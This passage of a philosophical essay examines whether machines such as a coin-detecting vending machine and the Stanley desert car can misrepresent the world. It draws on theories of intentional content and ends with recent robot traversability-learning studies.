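1. The robot's states have only derived meaning, because somebody built it to serve a purpose of their own.
2. Natural selection built us too, as what the biologist Richard Dawkins called "survival machines" for our genes.
3. Our states therefore have only derived meaning.

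An obvious objection is that we can hardly have derived our meanings from genes, because genes do not mean anything. Dennett agreed that genes are stupid and that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but he argued that it still selects things for some of their effects and not others. Hearts spread because they pump blood, not because they beat in a pleasing rhythm, even though they do both. Dennett thought this was enough to give a thing a function, and that nothing besides function gives a state its meaning. He concluded that if anything has original intentionality, natural selection does.

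This is a good argument against the view that a robot cannot have original intentionality simply because somebody designed it. It is less convincing as an argument that our own meanings are derived. The sleeper had an aim when she built the robot, but natural selection has no aims, so it had no meaning to pass on to us. In our case, "derived" can only mean that some process gave our states their functions, and a believer in original intentionality can accept that. The believer can add that a shopping list, unlike a thought, needs a reader who knows what the words mean. But the robot's states seem to need no reader either, since the only person they were meant to serve has been asleep for centuries. The example gives us reason to treat the robot and ourselves alike, but it does not show whether both have original intentionality or neither does.

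### The case for original intentionality

The intuitive case starts from tools such as a printed encyclopaedia, which contains information about thousands of things, but only for the people who use it. If we put the text into a computer that answers typed questions, a naive user may think somebody is replying, but the computer is still a tool and has only the goals we gave it. A chess computer's goal of beating us is more independent, but it also came from us. Dennett called this a persuasive theme and not really an argument. He was right, since at each step the reader simply has to agree that nothing important has changed.

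Fred Dretske, another defender of original intentionality, argued that the meaning of a person's belief helps to explain what she does, but that with machines "it isn't the meaning of the signs that figures in the explanation" (quoted by the philosopher Beckermann). The coin detector supports him, because its state meant one thing in Ohio and another in Panama, yet the machine released drinks for the same discs in both places. The meaning therefore had no effect on what happened inside it.

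Dretske told Dennett that an artefact could acquire original intentionality, though not at the moment of its creation, and that learning could make the difference. Suppose one of the survival robot's states now makes it drive towards the light because, in the robot's own past, that state went with finding energy. What the state indicated is then part of the reason the robot drives as it does. Dennett replied that natural selection does over many generations what learning does in one lifetime, so Dretske had no good reason to accept learned meanings and reject innate ones. A newly hatched cuckoo, for example, rolls the other eggs out of the nest. This behaviour has a purpose, although the chick never learned it and surely has no idea what the purpose is.

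Fodor wanted to explain error without appealing to purposes. He argued that if he mistakes a cow for a horse and says "horse", he does so only because the word already means horse, whereas horses would make him say it even if cows never did. Errors therefore depend on correct uses, but not the reverse. This one-way dependence is hard to find inside the coin detector, where quarters and slugs have their effect through the same properties. It does exist outside the detector, because nobody would make slugs if the machine did not accept quarters, but it depends on the slug makers' plans and so brings purposes back in. Dennett objected that Fodor could not show that "horse" means horse, rather than "horse or anything on four legs that looks like one", without looking into his own mind or appealing to what the word's mechanism is for. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, also concludes that neither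 Fodor's proposal nor Dretske's does what its author hoped.

Both sides beg the question at some point. Dennett imagines taking a man called Jones to a planet that has "schmorses", animals that only a trained biologist could tell from horses. Jones looks out of a window and sees one. Believers in original intentionality feel sure that he now has either a false belief about a horse or a true belief about a schmorse, even if nobody can find out which. But Dennett disputes that there is always a fact about which belief someone has, so he need not accept the feeling as evidence. Saying that we know our own meanings from the inside does not help, because Jones would feel equally sure of what he meant in either case.

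Dennett held that when two interpretations of a function are both well supported, there is no fact about which is right. Millikan, whom he counted as an ally, rejects this. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2000), she writes that "indeterminate evidence for history is not indeterminate history." If natural selection favoured a trait for one of its effects, it did so whether or not any biologist can now discover which effect it was. She accepts that selection sometimes pulls a trait in two directions, as with a peacock's tail that has to attract mates and still let the bird fly, but she thinks the resulting vagueness is confined to such cases. Dennett therefore needs a further reason to think there is no hidden fact, and the coin detector does not provide one, since his opponents already agreed with him about artefacts.

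### Four accounts of what makes a state wrong

Both sides can say that the detector was wrong about the slug by its owner's standards. They disagree about whether a machine's error can ever be its own, and the main theories of error also differ on this. Philosophers have not agreed on whether any of these theories works. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a post on a philosophy blog, reports that three philosophers with ties to Rutgers University think nobody properly solved the disjunction problem, though its author thinks the theories made important progress.

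Dretske distinguished what a sign indicates from what it has the function of indicating. A doorbell's ring is supposed to indicate that someone is pressing the button. When a short circuit causes the ring, it doesn't indicate this, so it misrepresents. Similarly, Q is supposed to indicate a US quarter, so it misrepresents when a slug triggers it. But because engineers assigned Q this function, Dretske would not count the error as the detector's own.

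Suppose instead that a detector learns its job over a week of trials in which it is rewarded for accepting quarters. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, sets out a dilemma for Dretske's account of such learning. On Dretske's early, strict definition, a state Q indicates a quarter only if P(quarter | Q) = 1, so Q must never occur without a quarter during training. If a slug triggers Q after training, that is clearly an error. But a single slug triggering Q during training would break the perfect correlation, and real learners often make mistakes. If a looser correlation is enough, the training can include some slugs, but then Q correlates with quarter-sized metal discs at least as well as with quarters, and nothing determines which of the two it means. Fodor made a related complaint, that Dretske needed a sharp line between training, when the state is still acquiring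 its meaning, and the time after it, when mistakes become possible. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, agrees that Dretske's combination of correlation and function fails, but thinks that how it fails points towards a better theory.

Millikan puts more weight on what uses a state than on what causes it. She holds that a thing's function depends on its history, not on what it can do now. Roughly, its function is whatever earlier things of the same kind did that explains why there are more of them. *Teleosemantics* illustrates her approach with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkeys run into trees at one call, look up at another and look down at a third. The calls mean leopard, eagle and snake because those are the dangers that the listeners' responses help them survive.

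In the vending machine, the part that releases the drink is like the listening monkey. Releasing drinks keeps such machines in use only if the coins are worth 25 cents to the owner, so Q means something like "US quarter" and not "disc of this weight". Q is false when a slug triggers it, and once the Panamanian owner has chosen the machine to collect balboas, it is also false when a US quarter triggers it. Some vagueness remains, since it is unclear, for example, whether the detector is wrong about a forgery so good that the bank accepts it. Millikan allows for similar vagueness in the frog's signal. She denies that the signal is about a dark speck, since catching dark specks did not in itself feed frogs, but thinks there may be no principled way to choose among a fly, food and certain protein molecules.

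On Millikan's account, whether the detector is wrong depends on a history that may have left no trace inside it. Bickhard, in *Robots and Representations*, thinks that an error that only a designer or user can define is an error for them, not for the system. He requires that the system itself be able to detect its errors. A fairly simple robot can do this by setting a pointer, before it acts, to an internal state that the action should lead to. If it pushes a door and ends up in some other state, it can register the mismatch and use it to learn or to choose a different action, without anyone comparing its internal states with the world.

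The ordinary coin detector anticipates nothing, so on Bickhard's account accepting a slug is not a mistake of its own. We could add a switch at the bottom of the coin tube and have the machine anticipate that each coin will trip it. If a bent slug jams halfway down, the machine can detect that something is wrong. But it would detect nothing wrong with a well-made slug, or with a balboa in Ohio, because both trip the switch. The machine can be wrong about whether the switch will trip, and moving it to Panama doesn't change that. Bickhard argues that large webs of such anticipations can amount to representing an object, as when a child knows that she can chew a toy block, throw it, or turn it over and back again. A coin machine's web would have to be very large to include which country's money it was taking. A failed anticipation is clearly the machine's own error, but the owner cares about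 whether it accepts the wrong coins or slugs.

Buckner also requires a system to detect its own errors, but he allows it to represent more than it can currently tell apart. On his account, a state represents whatever the system's own error correction would most likely revise it to track better in its present environment. Suppose an animal takes a plastic decoy for a duck. It predicts quacking and feathers, finds neither, and gives more weight to quacking next time, without needing to be told the right answer. Its first response was a mistake about ducks because its learning was already on course to track ducks. A frog that would go on snapping at pellets forever has no such content. Neither does the ordinary coin detector, or a neural network whose training has ended, unless something else in the system can correct it.

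Suppose a detector learns to predict the sound a coin will make from its weight and diameter. Slugs sound duller than quarters, so after some failed predictions the detector begins to treat them differently, and we can say that accepting its first slug was a mistake. Balboas have the same dimensions and metal as quarters, so the detector could never learn to tell them apart with the sensors it has. Buckner does not ascribe content finer than the best discriminations a system could learn to make. On his account, accepting a balboa in Ohio is not an error, even if the owner objects. It might be an error if the detector also had a camera that could see the face of the coin.

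Unlike the other accounts, Buckner's suggests an experiment. Ravens guard the food they hide when another raven is watching, but sceptics argued that they respond only to the direction of the other bird's gaze. Buckner and two colleagues taught ravens to look through a peephole to see where a person had hidden food, and then steal it. The researchers then let the ravens hide food next to an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of an unseen raven. There was no gaze to respond to, but the ravens hid their food as they did when another bird could see them. This supports the view that they represent seeing, although it has not convinced every sceptic. Engineers could test a learning robot similarly by giving it evidence of a mistake and observing what it changes.

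However, Buckner's account seems to rule out errors that nobody could ever learn to correct. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that our experiences of colour might be wrong about objects in the same way every time, and that theories such as Dretske's and Millikan's have difficulty allowing for this. Buckner's appears to have the same difficulty. For a designed part such as the coin detector, Millikan's account comes closest to what an engineer means by an error. Buckner's is more useful for a machine that learns, because what it would correct gives us a reason to prefer one content to another, whatever its designers intended.

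### Broken detectors and fooled ones

So far the detector has been in working order. A worn detector might also accept slugs, and a customer could not tell the difference. Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, separates malfunction from misrepresentation with the example of a fall on some steps. If an optical illusion makes her see ten steps when there are twelve, she misrepresents them even though her eyes and brain are working properly. If she falls because of arthritis, her body has malfunctioned, but she saw the steps correctly. If a sudden neural accident gave her double vision, a malfunction would have caused a misrepresentation.

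A working coin detector that accepts a well-made slug misrepresents it without malfunctioning. If the detector correctly accepts a quarter but the drink jams, the machine malfunctions without misrepresenting anything. A worn detector that accepts a washer does both. To tell whether a detector accepted an object because of wear or because of its design, the owner can try the same object in a new detector of the same model. If the new one accepts it too, a repair will not help, and she needs a better design.

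By contrast, when a detector is so badly smashed that it is always in state Q, that state no longer stands for anything, so the detector doesn't misrepresent the coins that go past. Millikan (1991), in *Compare and Contrast Dretske, Fodor, and Millikan on Teleosemantics*, argues more generally that a theory has to distinguish untrue representations from things that are not representations.

The philosopher John Haugeland doubted that biological function could explain how a healthy animal makes a mistake. He imagined a species of bird that avoids yellow butterflies because most of them are poisonous. If a healthy bird rejects a rare harmless one, he argued, we have no grounds for saying it mistook the butterfly for a poisonous one, because it responded just as normal birds do. Toribio replied that the bird avoids yellow to feed safely, and that avoiding yellow did not help this time because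 the environment was unusual. She called this "mindless misrepresentation". Her reply works if the content of the bird's state depends on what the avoidance is for, as Millikan thinks. Haugeland is right if the content depends on what triggers the avoidance, because the state then means only "yellow".

Toribio contrasted the bird with a trained logician who knows that London is larger than Paris, has just learned that Paris is larger than St Louis, and still asserts that St Louis is larger than London. The logician should have known better, because he had all the information he needed. A detector that can only weigh and measure coins never has enough information to recognise a balboa. If it also had a camera that clearly showed the coin's Panamanian design, and it accepted the coin as a US quarter anyway, it would make more sense to say it should have known better. An engineer would then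 look for the fault in how the machine combines its evidence rather than in its sensors.

### Error from the intentional stance alone

Someone who takes the intentional stance can identify many errors without any of these theories, by the same reasoning that made sense of the vacuum cleaner's retreat from the rug. In *Representationalism and Rationality*, Bielecka and Miłkowski apply this reasoning to Alice, who is waiting for a bus to her university because she does not know the company cancelled the service yesterday, and to a dog that searches the garden for a bone its owner has taken away. Unless we ascribe false beliefs to them, we have to call them irrational. Bielecka and Miłkowski think such agents must also have inner states with these contents, but they base this on a further argument about how agents learn from their mistakes.

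Whether the vending machine made a mistake depends on which goal we ascribe to it. If its goal is to sell drinks for quarters, it mistook the slug for a quarter. If its goal is to exchange a drink for any disc of a certain weight and size, it made no mistake. Both interpretations fit everything the machine does, and an interpreter who prefers the first is relying on what the machine's owner wants. She also can't use the intentional stance to determine whether the detector is worn or the slug was a good imitation, because the machine releases a drink either way.

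Millikan argues that even prediction from the intentional stance depends on assumptions about design. If you could see only a corner of a sheet of paper, and the marks on it matched the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm, you would expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of the city only if you thought it was a map. Similarly, a few sensible acts give us reason to expect more only if we suppose that something designed the system to act sensibly. Dennett, by contrast, held that we have to take the intentional stance to work out a thing's function. This dispute matters less for robots than for animals, because engineers usually leave a specification. But a specification may not settle what a machine is for. Dennett pointed out that someone who tries to make a pocket watch may end up with a useless watch that is an excellent paperweight.

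We can predict that the machine will release a drink by saying that it takes the slug for a quarter, but a description of the detector would work just as well. If we say in Panama that its state now means "quarter-balboa", we predict nothing new about the machine, though we do learn something about its owner. If both coins became common in both countries, the American owner would have a reason to pay for a detector that rejects quarter-balboas, and the Panamanian owner for one that rejects US quarters. A machine of the kind Buckner describes would make such corrections itself, as far as its sensors allowed, so knowing what its state means would help us predict its behaviour, in particular what it will do differently after a mistake.

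## Stanley, the desert car that labelled ground drivable or undrivable

A coin detector has one state to interpret, but Stanley, a driverless Volkswagen Touareg, had a map of such states, which it used to cross the Mojave desert. On 8 October 2005 it won the Grand Challenge, a race for robot vehicles that DARPA, the US military's research agency, had set up to encourage work on driverless navigation. Five of the 23 vehicles finished, and Stanley took just under seven hours. In the previous race, in 2004, no vehicle had got beyond the first 5% of the course.

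*Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) describes the car's software in detail. Two hours before the start, the organisers gave each team a list of 2,935 waypoints marking a corridor between 3 and 30 metres wide. Stanley had to find ground it could drive on inside the corridor, but it didn't have to work out a route to the finish. The team labelled the ground "drivable", "occupied" or "unknown", published the rule for assigning these labels, and reported what the car did when they were wrong. This makes Stanley an unusually good case for examining what an ascribed belief consists of.

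### From laser readings to a map

Five laser range finders on the roof pointed forwards and down at slightly different angles. Each scan measured 181 distances at half-degree intervals. The software combined each distance with the car's estimated position and tilt to calculate where the beam had hit the ground, including the height *Z* of that point. It then sorted the points into a grid of cells. It marked a cell as occupied by an obstacle if two nearby points differed in height by more than a threshold δ, and as drivable if the cell contained at least one point but no such pair. A cell with no points stayed unknown.

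This rule worked badly on its own. With δ at 15 cm, it reported obstacles on 12.6% of the ground that the team knew was drivable. The trouble came from small errors in the estimate of the car's tilt. If the estimate of the car's pitch (how far its nose points up or down) is off by half a degree, a point 25 metres ahead comes out about 22 cm too high or too low. If the lasers scan a patch of flat road twice, once with this error and once without, the road seems to have a 22 cm step in it. Instruments accurate enough to prevent this would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

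Thrun and colleagues noticed that the false steps tended to be larger when more time had passed between the two readings. They therefore modelled the error as a drift, in which the variance of the height difference grows in proportion to the elapsed time, and replaced the simple comparison with a probabilistic test:

*p*(|*Z*ₖ − *Z*ₘ| > δ) > α

*Z*ₖ and *Z*ₘ are heights measured at times *k* and *m*. The software marks an obstacle if the probability that the true heights differ by more than δ is greater than α.

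For example, suppose that two points seem to differ by 30 cm and that the lasers measured them a tenth of a second apart, an interval over which drift has a standard deviation of 5 cm. The probability that the real difference exceeds 15 cm is then about 99.9%. If the readings were 1.6 seconds apart, the variance would be sixteen times as large, so the standard deviation would be 20 cm and the probability would fall to about 79%. With α at 0.95, the software would mark an obstacle in the first case but not in the second.

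The paper gives 0.05 as an example value for α, which seems to make sense only as the false-alarm risk the team would accept. In the formula as printed, that value makes the test do the opposite of what they wanted. With a standard deviation of 20 cm, even two equal height readings would leave a 45% probability that the true heights differed by more than 15 cm, so the software would mark flat ground as an obstacle whenever the readings were far enough apart in time.

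The team still had to choose δ, α and the amount of drift to allow for. To do this, they had a person drive the car only over obstacle-free ground. They labelled every cell the car crossed as drivable and a strip on either side as obstacles, at a distance they set by hand based on the average width of the road. A program then adjusted the settings one at a time, kept each change that made the map agree better with these labels, and tried smaller changes when no change helped.

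On separate test data, the new test and the learned settings together cut the false-positive rate, the share of driven ground marked as an obstacle, from 12.6% to 0.002%. On a hectare of drivable ground, that would reduce the area falsely marked as obstacles from 1,260 square metres to 0.2. *ORT (other random topics)* (Zitnick, 2011), a lecture that reused the Stanford team's slides, gives 0.02% instead, which would still be a very large improvement.

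### What the camera added

The lasers could detect obstacles only up to about 22 metres ahead, which was far enough for driving at 25 mph. The team thought Stanley would have to reach 35 mph to complete the course, so they used a colour camera to look further.

The software picked out an area 10 to 20 metres ahead where the laser map showed every cell as drivable. It found the same area in the camera image and used the pixels there as examples of what drivable ground currently looked like. It grouped their colours into a few clusters and compared these with clusters from earlier images. If a new cluster was close to an old one, the software merged them, weighting each by its number of pixels. Otherwise it stored the new cluster and, when its memory was full, dropped the one with the fewest pixels. It then classified the rest of the image, apart from the sky. It counted pixels as drivable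 if they were close in colour to a stored cluster and belonged to a region connected to the area the lasers had checked. The resulting map often reached 70 metres ahead.

At the qualifying event, Stanley drove from a paved surface onto grass. While the lasers were mainly scanning the pavement, the colour model classified the grass as undrivable, although the car could easily drive on it. Once the car moved onto the grass, the model adapted in less than a second. Because colour was an unreliable guide, the team never let the camera map affect steering. If the map showed no drivable corridor within 40 metres, the car slowed to 25 mph, slow enough for the lasers to detect any obstacle in time.

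An observer who looks at the camera map and concludes that Stanley believes the grass is undrivable will wrongly expect the car to steer around it, when it will only slow down. In the camera map, "undrivable" means something closer to "not yet known to be safe at speed". In the laser map, an occupied cell makes the car steer away. Anyone who ascribes a belief about the ground to Stanley therefore has to know which map the belief is in, and she could not learn from the intentional stance alone that there are two maps.

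### A phantom obstacle

Suppose Stanley is driving along a flat dirt road when a bump tips its nose down and up again. The lasers scan the same stretch of road twice, and the pitch estimate for one scan is wrong by half a degree, so the road seems to have a 22 cm step. Without the allowance for drift, the software marks a group of cells in the middle of the road as occupied. Thrun and colleagues show a real map on which this happened. They write that the simpler method "hallucinates" a large occupied area, big enough to have forced the car off the road. The probabilistic test produced a map good enough to drive by from the same data.

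We can ascribe to Stanley the belief that there is an obstacle in the middle of the road, about 20 metres ahead. The belief is false because the road there is flat. To predict what the car will do, we also need its goals, which are easy to find in its planner. The planner compared possible paths by adding up penalties for running over obstacles, leaving the corridor and straying from the centre of the road. A car with that belief and those goals should leave the centre, pass the phantom obstacle on whichever side carries the lower penalty, and then return to the centre. The planner could change the car's sideways position slowly, which the team called a nudge, or as fast as the limit on sideways acceleration allowed, which they called a swerve and which included braking. An obstacle straight ahead usually called for a swerve, so we should also expect the car to move abruptly.

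The drift test didn't prevent every phantom obstacle on race day. The laser data stalled 17 times, for 0.3 to 1.1 seconds, nearly always between Mile 22 and Mile 35. The software then attached the wrong times to the readings, and phantom obstacles appeared on the map. The test could hardly have removed them, since it depended on knowing when the lasers had taken each reading. Four of these incidents caused significant swerves. In one, at Mile 22.37, Stanley drove briefly along the bank beside the road. In another, it swerved on an open lake bed with nothing in its way. The cause of the stalls is less clear. In a set of slides, Zitnick mentions a half-second delay and asks whether the hard drive or the Linux operating system was to blame.

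A spectator at the lake bed could have explained the swerve by saying that Stanley took something to be there, but there were other possible explanations, such as a steering fault. If the steering was at fault, the log should show a straight planned path that the car failed to follow. If Stanley had a false belief, the log should show a planned path that curved around a particular place and a group of cells there marked as occupied. The engineers found phantom obstacles. Ascribing the belief therefore implied something about the inside of the machine that the spectator couldn't see and the engineers could check, which made it more than a colourful description of the swerve.

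It also implies more than a single swerve, because several parts of the software used the laser map. Suppose the lasers scan a patch of soft sand and the software marks it as drivable because it is flat. The planner can then steer the car across it. The colour model may also use its pixels as examples of drivable ground. The camera map will then show similar sand 60 metres ahead as drivable, and that sand will not cause the car to slow down. Saying that Stanley takes the sand to be drivable therefore lets us predict both its steering and its speed, whereas a thermostat's "too hot" only operates a switch.

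A description of the software would also predict all this, but only if it included the current map. A description that included the map would already ascribe content, as with the robot that stored a map of corridors.

### What "drivable" means

The phantom is an error whether "occupied" means that the car cannot safely drive there or that the ground has a step of more than 15 cm. The label would be true only if it meant that two calculated heights differ by more than 15 cm. The robot vacuum cleaner's state could mean "too little light", and nothing in the robot counted against that, but Stanley's drift test does count against the corresponding interpretation. The test is meant to stop the software from relying on calculated heights when they are a poor guide to real ones. If the label were only about calculated heights, the original rule would always have been right, and the team would have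 had nothing to fix.

We still have to solve the other side of the disjunction problem, which is choosing among interpretations on which the label is about the ground. "Drivable" could mean that the car can drive there, that the ground is flat to within 15 cm, or that a human would drive there. These interpretations classify most boulders and most roads the same way, but they classify tall grass and flat desert beside the road differently.

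The training data favour reading "drivable" as "a human would drive here". The program that tuned the settings treated the human driver's path as drivable and the strips beside it as obstacles, whatever was in them. The software marked 22.6% of the strips as obstacles before tuning and 22.0% afterwards. If the training labels were correct, Stanley missed more than three quarters of the ground it should have avoided, and tuning made it slightly worse. Thrun and colleagues concluded that the labels were wrong, not the map, because most of the strips were flat and drivable. They kept the labels because labelling pixels by hand would have been tedious and the errors did not harm the tuning.

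Tuning could not have taught this classifier where people drive. The program could change the height threshold, the confidence threshold and the allowance for errors, but these affect only how the software compares heights, so it still couldn't distinguish a flat road from the flat desert next to it. This counts against the human interpretation on Buckner's account too, because he doesn't ascribe content finer than the distinctions a system could learn to make.

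The planner fits the flatness interpretation better. When it scored a path, it treated unknown ground like drivable ground, so that the car would not swerve around unmapped spots or shiny surfaces such as puddles. For steering, then, "drivable" meant only that the lasers had found no large step. The difference between drivable and unknown mattered elsewhere in the software, because the colour model learned only from areas in which every cell was labelled drivable.

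The designers' purpose supports reading "drivable" as "the car can drive here". They wanted Stanley to get through the desert quickly and undamaged, and a step of 15 cm mattered to them only as a sign of something that could prevent this. Their comments on errors also support this reading. They considered the software's inability to tell tall grass from rocks a limitation. If "undrivable" meant only that there was a step of more than 15 cm, the label could be true of tall grass, and they would have had no reason to call this a limitation. They also called the grass at the qualifying event "clearly drivable" when the camera map showed otherwise.

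The designers' interpretation seems best to me only in the way that calling a clock slow is best. Both descriptions identify what the device was for, and so what would count as fixing it.

The designers' interpretation is less useful for predicting the next few seconds. Someone who knows that Stanley avoids undrivable ground, and that the car could easily push through the tall grass ahead, might expect it to keep going. Someone who knows that the software checks for steps in height will expect the car to go around the grass. An engineer investigating an error needs the flatness interpretation to explain why the software applied the label, and the designers' interpretation to explain why that was a mistake.

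### Does Stanley refute Searle?

Parisien and Thagard (2008) concluded in *Robosemantics* that Stanley refutes semantic arguments against the possibility of strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program would really have a mind. They asked what the car's success in navigating the world shows about representation. They reviewed its hardware and software, described how these enable it to represent the world, and discussed what the computational structures in a robot mean.

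The best-known semantic argument is Searle's. He imagined himself in a room, following a program for responding to Chinese characters so well that people outside think there is a Chinese speaker inside, though he understands no Chinese. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains, he meant this to show that computers only manipulate strings of symbols by syntactic rules, and have no understanding of what the symbols mean. The argument runs roughly as follows:

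1. A computer program manipulates symbols only according to their form.
2. Manipulating symbols according to their form is not enough to give them meaning.
3. The states of a mind have meaning.
4. Running a program is therefore not enough for having a mind.

Stanley is a natural counterexample to the view that no state of a computer can mean anything. The "occupied" label on a map cell is a symbol in a program, but a rock in the road normally causes the label, and the label causes the car to avoid the rock. Searle in his room has no such connection to the things the Chinese characters are about.

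Searle could accept all this and keep his argument. The second premise is about programs alone, whereas Stanley is a program connected to lasers and a steering motor, driving through a desert. Searle held that the program of the robot with a camera and limbs would still understand nothing, and the same verdict applies to Stanley. If Parisien and Thagard are right that Stanley represents the world, then the connections between a computer and its surroundings can supply meaning that the program lacks on its own. That would defeat an argument that rules out meaning in every computer-controlled machine, but not the narrower claim that a program is insufficient by itself. It also gives us no reason to think that Stanley understands anything. Parisien and Thagard don't need to claim that it does, because they are responding to an argument that strong AI is impossible.

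Searle could also say that an occupied cell has only derived intentionality, because its meaning depends on what the team wanted. The argument for the designers' interpretation of "drivable" partly supports him, since it relied on the team's own comments about what counted as an error. The phantom obstacle on the lake bed is harder for him to dismiss. There was no step in the ground and nothing to avoid, so the label was wrong on every interpretation that connects it with the desert. But neither this nor the car's success in the race settles whether the label was wrong by a standard of the car's own.

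This kind of argument starts from how the car works, so it doesn't depend on whether the intentional stance helps us predict what Stanley will do. On Dennett's view, by contrast, we could ascribe beliefs to Stanley from its behaviour, without looking at the software. Here both approaches support ascribing the same belief, because the belief that explains the swerve corresponds to a group of cells that engineers can find in the log. That correspondence is good evidence for the inner-state reading of this particular ascription. It wouldn't justify the same reading for a machine whose behaviour is just as easy to interpret but which has nothing like a map inside it.

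### Are the labels only human conventions?

One might object that Stanley's labels mean something only to people. According to Freestone, in *Semantics in robotics*, labels are "purely conventional", the product of a history of human interaction. His example is an ornamental mug that looks like any other. A robot could measure the mug perfectly and still not know that nobody in the house drinks from it, because that is a fact about the household's habits. The robot would have to learn it by being told or by watching people. *An Internal Model Principle For Robots* (2024) proposes more generally that any assignment of meanings to a robot's states is "inherently arbitrary", like the link between a word and what it stands for.

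Stanley's programmers could have swapped the labels "drivable" and "occupied" on the cells, or replaced them with 0 and 1, and the car would have driven the same way as long as they changed the planner to match. The English word "drivable" therefore adds nothing to what the state means for the car.

But if the programmers had swapped the labels and left the planner alone, Stanley would have steered towards the rocks. The conditions that produce a state and the way the rest of the car responds to it are what matter, and neither is a convention. A large boulder would stop the car whatever anybody called it. Freestone himself distinguishes conventions of human behaviour from a robot's own mappings from sensor data to action, which roboticists don't call semantics. Stanley's occupied cells belong to such a mapping. He also quotes with approval the physicist Ed Fredkin's remark that information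 gets its meaning from the process that interprets it. In Stanley, that process is mainly the planner, so even this modest account gives an occupied cell a meaning that doesn't depend on its name.

Freestone would not conclude that the cell has content, because he thinks science should do without content altogether and treat the idea that one thing is "about" another as a product of how we think. But his reasons apply to human brains as much as to laser maps, so anyone who thinks a driver can be wrong about a rock but Stanley can't needs a different argument.

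The objection is much stronger against "a human would drive here". People crossing open desert keep to a track partly because others have used it, and a table of heights doesn't show this. The team's training strips depended on a distance that they set by hand, and DARPA had set the edges of the race corridor. If Stanley had strayed outside the corridor onto good ground, it would have broken a rule that no laser could detect. Each ascription therefore has to be checked separately, because the belief that this is the edge of the course needs a human convention to make it false, unlike the belief that there is an obstacle ahead.

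### Learning from the wheels

Stanley could not learn from detecting an obstacle that wasn't there. Once its software had marked a cell as an obstacle, it stopped testing that cell, so later readings of the flat road could not clear it. Stanley drove along the bank at Mile 22.37 without harm, but this did not change its laser classifier. The car did adjust its speed based on experience, slowing down after hitting a rut and gradually speeding up if no more followed, but its standard for obstacles stayed where the team had set it. More recent systems learn traversability, meaning what ground a vehicle can cross, from records of actual driving. This might seem to give the vehicle a standard of its own.

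Bonilla, Boisvert and colleagues (2026), in *FLINT*, compared three ways of turning the same drives into training labels. The first labels only the strip that the wheels will cross in the next two seconds as traversable, and samples ground well outside that strip as untraversable. The second divides the image into objects and surfaces, and labels a whole surface as traversable if at least 5% of it overlaps the strip. It treats only the sky as certainly untraversable and leaves everything else unlabelled, on the grounds that a vehicle may be able to drive over grass even if it hasn't done so. Stanley's team, by contrast, labelled the strips beside the road as undrivable. The third method groups parts of the image by visual similarity and labels the groups that overlap the strip.

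The researchers tested the resulting models and a model trained on human labels on a wheeled Husky robot, on the same route and the same day. The two methods that spread the label to whole surfaces or similar-looking areas did better than the human-labelled model, and the best kept the robot driving autonomously over 99% of the route. With the method that used only the strip, the operator had to intervene often. The human-labelled model had far fewer training images, about 3,000 against more than 100,000, so the comparison doesn't prove that labels from driving are better than labels from people. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because the strip method used the same drives as the two successful ones and still did badly.

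The result matters here because the wheels had crossed the same ground in all three cases. A rule the researchers chose determined whether a model's output meant "the wheels will go here" or "this is the same sort of surface as the wheels went over". They note that earlier systems used other definitions, such as where a legged robot had safely put its feet or where a vehicle had driven without a collision, and that none is obviously right. With learning from driving, no human has to label each image, but somebody still has to decide what the driving is evidence of.

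Bonilla and colleagues also warn that labels depend on the abilities of the vehicle that collected them. A robot that can crush brush will label it traversable, and the label will be wrong for a smaller robot that gets stuck there. Their own labels came from recordings of an all-terrain vehicle but were used by the Husky. If the Husky had got stuck in brush that the other vehicle could flatten, we could call its state false, since that state was guiding the Husky, or true of the vehicle it came from. As with the coin machine in Panama, the answer depends on whether we judge the state by its current use or by the label's history.

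This problem is smaller for a vehicle that learns from how its own wheels slip. In *Learning to Drive on Mars*, Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used records of 45 km of driving by NASA's Perseverance rover. The rover's existing navigation system relies mainly on the shape of the ground, much as Stanley's lasers did, so it can miss flat sand in which the wheels slip. The researchers measured slip by comparing how far the wheels' turning should have moved the rover with how far its cameras showed it had moved. If the wheels turned enough for one metre and the rover advanced 70 cm in the same direction, the slip was 0.3. They trained a model to predict slip from images, and so defined traversability by how this rover moves on the ground instead of by a human category such as "sand".

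The model predicts a range of slip values for each part of an image. If *q*₁₀, *q*₅₀ and *q*₉₀ are the values below which it expects slip to fall 10%, 50% and 90% of the time, its score for the ground is

max(*q*₉₀ − *q*₁₀, *q*₅₀)

and a high score tells the planner to keep away. Suppose the three values for a sand ripple are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The score is 0.5, because the model expects a lot of slip. For a boulder unlike anything the rover has driven over, they might be 0, 0.1 and 0.7. The score is then 0.7, although the model's middle estimate is that the wheels will hardly slip at all. A high score therefore means "the wheels will slip here, or there is no telling", and the designers put the "or" there on purpose. Stanley's planner treated unknown ground as drivable, whereas this one treats uncertain ground as something to avoid. If someone says that the rover takes the boulder to be slippery,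 she has ascribed the wrong belief, even though she will correctly predict that it goes round.

Slip gives the model a way to be wrong that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the ground. If it predicts a slip of 0.1 and the rover measures 0.5, the prediction was false of this vehicle on this sand. Human judgement still enters the training, since the model also learned from rocks and ripples that the rover's drivers or its navigation system had avoided. The model also does not correct itself. The researchers trained it on the recorded drives and tested it on a similar rover on Earth, without further training. The data would show any mismatch between predicted and measured slip, but only the researchers would use it. That falls short of what Buckner asks for, and of Bickhard's requirement that the system detect its own errors.

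The case for ascribing beliefs is stronger for systems that keep learning while they drive. *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments* (2026) presents one called COTRATE, which guided two different robots along paths that took less effort than those chosen by earlier methods. It scores ground by comparing sensor data with the features of smooth terrain, so its designers still chose smoothness as the standard. Within that standard, though, ascribing a belief about the ground can help us predict what the robot will do in a way that it couldn't with Stanley. If such a robot takes a patch of gravel to be smooth and then has a rough ride over it, we can expect it to treat the next patch of similar gravel differently, whereas Stanley, given the same readings, would have applied the same label again.

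## Three crashes explained by what the cars took to be there

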